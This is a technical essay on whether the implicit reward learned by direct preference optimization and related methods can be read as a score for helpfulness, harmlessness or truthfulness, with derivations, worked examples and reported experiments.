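# Do the implicit rewards in direct preference methods mean helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness?

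## The reward that DPO defines, and what it would take to interpret it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers had been using to turn raw text predictors into assistants. RLHF trains a second network to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the second network. Developers took it up quickly. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B and the open Tülu models among those trained with DPO or a variant.

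DPO still produces a score. Anyone with both the trained model and the model it started from can compute how much more probable training made any given answer. In the mathematics of DPO this number is a reward, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If the judges who compared the answers were looking for harmless ones, the number might be interpreted and used as a harmlessness score. Whether that is justified depends on how the number arises and how it performs when tested.

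### Preference pairs and explicit reward models

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x and two answers, the chosen one (written y_w, for "winning") and the rejected one (y_l). The judge may be a person or a machine, and in most of today's popular datasets, according to Lambert, it is a strong language model. Some developers use no judge. For SmolLM 3, a small open model, its developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Either way, the label is a single bit that records which answer won but not why.

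Getting from wins to scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

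RLHF fits an explicit reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number, and its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, meaning the language model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers, so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

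The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the frozen model from which training starts. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the answers the policy generates, and β sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

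### From the reward to a log ratio

DPO starts from the same objective. Write out the KL term, gather everything under one average, and the policy has to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r(x, y)/β. Now define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

which is the number that rescales π_ref · exp(r/β) into a proper distribution, with probabilities that sum to one. Call that distribution π_r. Once Z(x) is in place, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between π and π_r, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π_r itself:

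$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

Nobody can use this formula directly, because the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible answer. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them. It cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the label in terms of two language models. Putting the policy in training where the unknown best policy stood, and minimising the negative log probability of the labels, yields the DPO loss:

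$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here i is w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one, and the average is over the preference pairs. The implicit reward is r̂ = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and the reward margin is r̂ for the chosen answer minus r̂ for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions this form loses no generality, though *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-answer example in which the trained policy reverses a true preference. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. The original code, which Lambert reproduces, computes "chosen rewards" and "rejected rewards" but detaches them from the gradient, so they serve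 only for monitoring.

### Two answers, with numbers

Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers that of the rejected answer from 0.05 to 0.01. The chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.041. The rejected answer's is 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.05), or −0.161. The margin is about 0.20, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a 55 per cent chance that the chosen answer wins. Before training, both rewards were zero and the chance was 50 per cent. Training has reduced the loss from 0.693 to 0.60.

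About four fifths of that margin comes from making the rejected answer, which was already unlikely, even less likely. The margin can therefore be large even when the chosen answer becomes little or no more likely. Lambert describes a common outcome in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers but lowers that of the rejected one more. The chosen answer then has a negative reward.

The reward also measures how much an answer's probability changed from the reference model to the policy, not how probable the answer is now. If a third answer to the same prompt went from a probability of 0.05 to 0.10, its reward would be 0.069, well above the chosen answer's 0.041, although the policy would still be three times as likely to produce the chosen answer. An excellent answer gets a reward of zero if the reference model already gave it as often as it should and the policy keeps its probability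 the same.

Real answers have far smaller probabilities than these, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens, and small shifts add up. For the Bradley-Terry chance to reach 90 per cent at β = 0.1, the relative odds of the two answers must change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A 200-token answer can produce that entire change if each token becomes about 12 per cent more probable.

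### What plays the role of the reward in IPO, KTO and SimPO

Several later methods also learn directly from judgements but change the quantity they compare. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which bases its loss on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) dropped the reference model.

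| Method | What plays the role of the reward | Reference model | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log ratio of policy to reference model | Yes | Widens the margin between chosen and rejected |
| IPO | In theory, the chance of beating an answer from a baseline policy; in the loss, the log ratio | Yes | Pulls the gap between the two log ratios to a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ is the price of leaving the reference model |
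| KTO | The log ratio, minus an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved | Yes | Raises it for answers marked desirable and lowers it for undesirable ones; needs no pairs |
| SimPO | β × log probability under the policy, divided by the answer's length | No | Pushes chosen above rejected by at least a set margin γ |

IPO's fixed target addresses a weakness that Azar and colleagues found in DPO. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite gap in reward, and the DPO loss drives the loser's probability towards zero however large β is. IPO's theoretical reward also has a plain meaning by definition, as the chance that people prefer an answer, but it doesn't show which qualities they approved of.

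SimPO differs from the other methods because its reward contains no comparison with an earlier model, so it cannot measure what training changed. A bland, predictable sentence scores well under it even before preference training. Findings about DPO's implicit reward do not apply to SimPO without new evidence.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness

The names that people give to rewards come largely from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. An honest one gives accurate information,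 states confidence that matches its accuracy (it is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent) and is candid about its own abilities and internal state. Truthfulness is narrower and concerns only whether the statements in an answer are accurate. A true answer can still be dishonest in the paper's sense, for instance if it states a guess as a certainty.

These definitions are loose, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) remarks. Askell and colleagues concede that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context. The qualities also overlap. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding what is in a person's interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same thing. Askell and colleagues keep them apart because in practice it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. The two can also conflict, most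 plainly when one person wants help in hurting another.

Anthropic's interface typically had people pick the most helpful *and* honest response, so one label stood for two qualities. In the original DPO experiments, the meaning of the reward was known in only one of three tasks, writing film reviews, where a sentiment classifier had produced the pairs and the true reward was therefore positive sentiment. For summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no true reward and counted how often OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the output above a baseline. Even what people prefer is not always clear. When several people judged the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time in one comparison and 87 per cent in another.

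### Four tests of an interpretation

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with questionnaires. They use the word "construct" for a quality that can't be measured directly the way height can, a comparison taken from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality its users say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied the idea to computational systems, and later papers applied it to language models, including *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which deals with benchmarks. Rewards should get the same scrutiny. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job but are studied in mostly separate literatures, and that both are prone to spurious correlations.

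If DPO's implicit reward measures harmlessness, it should rise with independent ratings of harmlessness when other qualities stay fixed. Those ratings can't be the labels used in training, because accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset shows only that the reward recovers that dataset's labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that implicit rewards do this less well than explicit ones on unfamiliar prompts. Holding other qualities fixed is hard because a refusal tends to be harmless, unhelpful and short all at once. One approach is to rate each quality on a separate scale, then measure how much of the reward margin is associated with the difference in harm after controlling for the rest. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) has such scales, rating harm from 0 to 3 and helpfulness and length separately. Another approach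 is to write answers that differ in only one respect. To test factuality, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, obtained some of its wrong answers by instructing a model to insert subtle factual errors.

The reward should also not rise with unrelated features, of which length is the most commonly suspected. A log ratio summed over tokens can grow larger in a long answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and Askell and colleagues had already suspected their preference models of learning "trivial" features such as text length. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a check from psychometrics. A measure of one quality should predict outcomes tied to that quality better than outcomes tied to another, as a depression scale should predict depression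 better than anxiety. There is no agreed threshold for failing this check. Authorship allows a sharper test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, argues that if one construct alone drives the results, the developer that built a model should have no effect on its score. By the same logic, a harmlessness reward should not depend on which model wrote an answer once the harm in the answer is fixed. That standard is hard to meet when the data take all chosen answers from a large model and all rejected ones from a small model.

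A feature of an answer can be unrelated to one quality but relevant to another. Length has nothing to do with truth, but Askell's definition of helpfulness includes concision, so a helpfulness reward may rightly be lower for padded answers.

If a reward measures harmlessness, rewording an answer without changing what makes it harmless should not change the reward, or should at least change it by much less than the difference between harmless and harmful answers. *RewardBench 2* includes a similar test, in which a reward model should score every correct answer above any wrong one without strongly preferring one of several equivalent correct answers. This is especially hard for an implicit reward because it is computed from the probability of an exact string of tokens. Dividing by the reference model's probability helps, since a clumsy phrasing is improbable under both the trained model and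 the reference model, but the loss does not guarantee that the two effects cancel.

Finally, the reward should predict what the model does. It may not, because a model writes answers according to their probability, while the implicit reward measures how much training changed that probability. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the chosen answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for judges who disagree. If 60 per cent of them favour one answer, β is 0.1, and the reference model favoured the other answer by more than about 58 to 1, the best DPO policy still produces the minority's answer more often, even though its implicit reward ranks the majority's answer higher. A reward could therefore rank answers by harmlessness quite well while the model continues to write harmful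 ones.

All of these tests require somebody to name a quality or a rival explanation in advance, but sparse autoencoders let researchers search without a fixed list. While a language model reads a text, its internal state at each token is a vector of thousands of numbers, which seldom mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert this vector into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from the nonzero entries. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the number or size of the nonzero entries. Each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and label it accordingly, for example "markdown list" or "refusal". They can then check which features go with a high reward, including ones nobody would have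 thought to rate. The labels are interpretations, usually based on a sample of examples, and a feature labelled "refusal" may also respond to apologies.

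## Why an equivalent reward can still be opaque

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward is equivalent to the reward behind the preferences, but only in a narrow sense of "equivalent". The proof doesn't show that the two rewards mean the same thing, or that the implicit reward measures harmlessness if the judges were looking for harmlessness.

### What the theorem proves

Two rewards r and r′ are equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), which means that they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels within a pair just as the Z(x) term did in the derivation of DPO. They also lead to the same best policy. Adding f(x) multiplies exp(r/β) by one common factor for every answer, Z(x) grows by that factor too, and the probabilities stay where they were. Rafailov and colleagues state these two facts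 as lemmas. Their Theorem 1 adds that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). To construct it, take any reward in the class and subtract a quantity that depends only on the prompt:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y')\Big)$$

DPO uses the only reward in the equivalence class for which π_ref · exp(r̂/β) sums to one without further normalization.

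Suppose β is 1, a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their true rewards are 2 and 1. The quantity to subtract is 1.62, so DPO's rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The rewards still differ by 1, and the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73 per cent with either pair of rewards.

The theorem therefore shows which rewards produce the same choices and the same trained model, but not why the judges chose as they did. Any quality or mixture of qualities that would produce the same win rates is equally consistent with it.

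### Comparing answers to different prompts

Suppose a second prompt has two answers with true rewards of 12 and 11. DPO's rewards for them are again 0.38 and −0.62. If the true reward measured harmlessness, both answers to the first prompt could be dangerous and both answers to the second harmless, yet the implicit rewards would be the same for both prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using the implicit reward to find the most harmful answers in a log of conversations, or to block every answer below a fixed cut-off. A reward of zero also doesn't mean that an answer is neutral. The average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's answers must equal 1, so if some answers have positive rewards, others must have negative ones, even if every answer to the prompt is harmless.

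Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Many reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited, so the data only partially identify the reward. They compare sources of data and uses of a reward by their invariances, meaning the changes to a reward that make no difference. DPO's choice of offset does no harm to training because it does not change the best policy, but it can change which responses pass a cut-off shared by all prompts.

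The implicit reward is even more ambiguous within an answer, so splitting the log ratio into tokens does not reliably show which words earned the reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that the offset cancels when whole answers are compared, but not when tokens or reasoning steps are, because each step has its own offset that carries over into the next. Suppose an answer has two steps and each contributes 0.1 to the implicit reward. True rewards of −2.9 and 3.1 would lead to the same policy, because they also total 0.2. The first step could therefore be a serious mistake that the second repairs, or both could be mildly good.

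### Dependence on the reference model

Changing the reference model can change an answer's implicit reward and reverse the ranking of two answers, even when the trained policy stays the same. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.3. If the reference model gives the first answer a probability of 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11. If a different reference model gives it 0.6, the reward is −0.07. Both reference models give the second answer 0.2, so its reward is 0.04 in either case. The second answer therefore ranks below the first under one reference model and above it under the other.

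If DPO reached its ideal solution from two different reference models, the labels would fix the same reward margins in both cases, and the policies would differ instead. But training does not reach that solution exactly, so the margins can depend on the reference model, and people who download a model may not know which one its developer used. The reference model can also be improvised. For Anthropic's dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable reference model, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen answers alone. That fine-tuning already makes the chosen answers more probable, and the implicit reward leaves out this gain because it is measured relative to the fine-tuned model.

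### Several qualities in one number

If judges give helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, answers with respective scores of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all get a reward of 2. The first answer might be full instructions for something risky, and the last a flat refusal.

Even if the weights were known, the two scores could not be recovered from the reward, because a single number does not determine two unknowns. With helpfulness counting double, the rewards become 4, 3 and 2, but an answer that scores (1, 2) would also get a reward of 4. Margins are ambiguous in the same way. Under equal weights, a margin of 1 may mean that the chosen answer is slightly more harmless and otherwise equal, or that it is more helpful by 3 and less harmless by 2. A reward can follow harmlessness closely across a whole dataset and still be an unreliable measure of it for a particular pair.

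### Judges with different aims

The weights may also vary from judge to judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. This score reflects how often people prefer an answer and gives too little weight to strong preferences.

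Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Including the information helps users by 1.2 units on average, but 80 per cent of them prefer answers without it. Answers that include it therefore get a lower reward, even though the company asked users which answers were helpful.

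Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when people disagree about some answers in a different way than they do about others, which seems likely for answers about safety or politics.

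Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to DPO's implicit reward. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user judge three answers. One type values them at 6, 1 and 4, the other at 3, 9 and 4. Both types rank the third answer second, but DPO's reward ranks it last. Which answer ranks highest depends on how often each answer is sampled for the dataset, even when users' preferences stay the same. The second answer ranks highest when the third makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers, and the first ranks highest when the third makes up 4 per cent.

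Pooled preferences may form a cycle. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), people prefer answer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. No set of three rewards can reproduce these preferences, because the reward differences around the cycle must add up to zero. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every answer the same reward. Equal rewards would normally suggest that people are indifferent, but here they prefer one answer by two to one in every pair. Dong and colleagues show that the problem also affects DPO, and that a richer internal representation can expose more of these conflicts because it lets the model tell more answers apart.

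Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on Anthropic's dialogue data, where half of the labels mark the more helpful and honest answer and half mark the more harmless one. They trained explicit reward models on each half and on both together. Then they showed each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

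| Labels used in training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward trained on both halves scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, so it is not a harmlessness score. It also predicts helpfulness slightly less well than the reward trained on helpfulness alone. The harmlessness reward predicts helpfulness no better than chance, which suggests that the two sets of labels reflect different criteria.

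Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, the answer itself accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in reward with helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels and only 53 per cent with both. In another version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The labels evidently contained information about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that is lost when the reward is a single number. DPO's implicit reward is also a single number, although this experiment did not include DPO.

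### Reward or regret

A judge may also be responding to something other than the merits of the text in front of them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, contrast two accounts of how people compare stretches of behaviour. On the usual account, people add up the reward earned in each. On the other, they judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best that was possible from its starting point:

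$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward earned} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here V* is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given point. In the paper's example, each step earns −1, so two routes of two steps both earn −2. One route is optimal and has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, as it would if it led two steps away from the goal, because the walker would waste two steps and need two more to undo them. If people judged the routes only by earned reward, they would be indifferent between them, but most people would surely pick the one that leads to the goal.

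If people do judge by regret, training fits the negative of regret, which reinforcement learning researchers call the optimal advantage. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from this assumption and derive a training method in which the log probability of an action under the best policy, suitably scaled, equals the action's advantage. DPO is the special case in which the two stretches of behaviour being compared are single actions that start from the same point. The formula for r̂ above has the form of an advantage, since it subtracts a value for the prompt from the reward of an answer.

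The distinction hardly matters for one complete answer to one prompt. Knox and colleagues note that the two accounts coincide when both segments start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance events, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) repeats the point. The distinction matters more in conversations, because they continue after each reply. Suppose one reply answers a vague question at once and has a helpfulness of 2, while another asks what the user meant, which has no value in itself but will probably lead to an answer worth 5. A judge who thinks ahead prefers the clarifying question. Its higher reward then reflects what the judge expected to happen next, rather than the helpfulness of the question itself.

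The evidence that people judge by regret is suggestive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox and others, 2022) found that regret described human preferences better than earned reward did, but Hejna and colleagues note that researchers had tested earlier regret-based algorithms only in simple grid worlds. Their own method did well on some sets of human labels for simulated robots and badly on one. They attribute the bad result to a labeller who followed rules planned in advance, so whether people judge by regret may depend on how they are asked. Kim and colleagues apply a version of the idea to language models and report gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks. Those gains support the assumption as a tool for training, but they don't show that people actually judge by regret.

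Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking an advantage for a reward does fairly little damage to training, and that using an exact advantage as a reward even preserves the best policies. But the mistake may still lead people to misinterpret what was learned, as the offsets between prompts may.

### When the network cannot express the true reward

The equivalence theorem assumes that the policy can adopt any probabilities. Real networks can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, and an adjustment that makes one answer more probable affects others as well. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO then projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the network can express. It finds the expressible reward that minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears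 in the data.

The paper's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable. Relative to C, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. Setting βθ to 1 correctly puts A's reward 1 above C's, but it also gives B an implicit reward of −1, which is 2 below A's. That gap implies an 88 per cent chance that people prefer A to B, when the true chance is 27 per cent. Even if the preference data are unlimited and error-free, training with β = 10 lowers the probability of B from 33.3 to 30.1 per cent, raises that of A to 36.7 per cent, and reduces the average true reward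 from 2 to 1.97.

Working out the other cases shows how much depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain:

| Comparisons in the data | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, relative to C | 1 | 2 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Nearly all A against C | 1 | −1 | 0 | A, C, B |
| Nearly all A against B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | B, C, A |

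The right answer comes first in the last two rows, but C still outranks A. More data would not change this, because one parameter that pushes A and B in opposite directions always leaves C in the middle.

A language model has billions of parameters, so its distortions should be less crude than these, and the paper's general analysis applies to large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model. The paper's experiments give some idea of the practical effect by comparing DPO with a proposed remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each training answer. The corrections are restricted to directions that should leave the ideal RLHF policy unchanged. After training on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved on its starting accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 14 per cent with DPO and by 32 per cent with AuxDPO.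 A much smaller Qwen model got 8 per cent worse with DPO and 18 per cent better with AuxDPO. These results fit the paper's diagnosis, but they don't show how many individual pairs DPO had reversed.

Under misspecification, the projected reward can reverse the ranking that the preference data gives to answers to the same prompt, and the error may fall on pairs that the data seldom covered. The other problems, an offset between prompts and a mixture of qualities, do not change that ranking.

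### The log ratio as information

There is another way to read the log ratio, which does without the word "reward". Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, treat training as an update in the sense of Bayes' rule. The reference model describes what answers were likely beforehand, some information X arrives, and the policy describes what is likely afterwards. If X depends only on the text, and not on which model wrote it, then

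$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \propto P(X \mid y)$$

If X were "this answer is safe", the implicit reward would be β times the log probability that the answer is safe, plus a constant. At β = 0.1, an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being safe would then score 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, higher than one with a 10 per cent chance. This interpretation would be convenient, and it also explains why the formula includes the reference model, since information is always relative to what one already knew.

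It is hard to say what X is. Won and colleagues prove that a suitable X exists for any two models that give every text nonzero probability, so its existence is no evidence that it matches a concept people have a word for. X could be "safe", or it could be "safe, or long and full of bullet points, but not both". This reading replaces the question of what the reward measures with the question of what the model learned, which may be a better question but is no easier to answer.

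Won and colleagues prove that when preferences encode exactly the information needed to get from the reference model to the target policy, the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is the only form of reward, up to a constant, with which preference training recovers the target. To test whether real data are like this, they trained a Mistral model on each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, once with the log ratio as the reward and once with the policy's log probability alone. A separate reward model scored the answers higher when training had used the log ratio. They also estimated how widely the learned information was spread over possible answers, and on both datasets it was more spread out than the reference model's distribution. They suggest that this is typical of labels that mix many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety. If they are right,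 the information encoded in an ordinary preference dataset is unlikely to represent any single quality.

In DPO's defense, its equivalence result was meant to yield a good policy, not to establish what the reward means. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that for this purpose it is enough to recover "an arbitrary reward function from the optimal class". The explicit reward model in RLHF can also shift by an amount that depends on the prompt, and it also compresses several qualities and many judges' preferences into one number. Replacing DPO's reward with an explicit one would remove the dependence on a reference model and on what the policy can express, but the other problems would remain. Calling either number "harmlessness" is a separate empirical claim. For DPO, the fairest test of that claim uses the margin between two answers to the same prompt, computed with the reference model used in training.

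## Preference pairs labelled for one quality: helpfulness, harmlessness, factuality

A developer who wants a harmlessness score could avoid mixing qualities by having judges label every pair for harmlessness alone. Helpfulness would never enter the labels, and the reward should inherit the one quality that did. The theorem of Rafailov and colleagues gives this argument real force. Suppose each answer has some true amount of the quality, q(x, y), and the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with q as the reward. After ideal training, the margin between any two answers to the same prompt would then match their difference in q:

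$$\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) = q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)$$

This also applies to unlabelled pairs. If one answer were twice as long as the other, or far more polite, that difference would not affect the margin unless q differed too. This would be about as strong a basis as possible for saying that the implicit reward means q.

But the argument holds only if the labels depend on q itself rather than on something that usually accompanies it, the data cover the kinds of answers people later want to score, and training comes close to the ideal solution.

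### Pairs ranked by factual accuracy

Factuality is a good first case because software can judge it, which keeps annotators' tastes out of the labels. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama-1 model write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people and answer six questions about each of 200 medical conditions, six times per question. They held back 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing.

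Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, such as a birth year or an instrument played. A smaller model then checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, and the answer's score was the share of claims the article supported. They paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. Ignoring ties, this gives 13,320 training pairs for biographies and 13,500 for medicine.

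A second set of labels used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers served as a proxy for truth. The table gives the results for Llama-2, per answer, on the held-out people and conditions.

| Training of Llama-2 | True claims, biographies | False claims, biographies | True claims, medicine | False claims, medicine |
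|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta's own RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

With Wikipedia labels, false claims fell by more than half in biographies and by almost half in medicine. True claims rose, so the model did not become more accurate merely by writing less. Paid human checkers also found that the accuracy of Llama-1's answers rose after DPO, from 58 to 85 per cent for biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent for medicine, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the scoring software.

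One would expect these results if the reward tracked factuality, but Tian and colleagues counted claims in newly generated text and did not test whether the log ratio ranks answers by accuracy. The sentences also became plainer, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. GPT-4 judged the tuned model less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. A reward for plain, impersonal prose would explain some of the same behaviour.

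The labels record which answer scored higher but not by how much, so a pair with 81 and 80 per cent accuracy is labelled the same way as a pair with 95 and 20. They therefore reflect an answer's rank among the ten samples rather than its share of true claims. The score also counts every claim equally, so a wrong birth year lowers a biography's score as much as an invented career.

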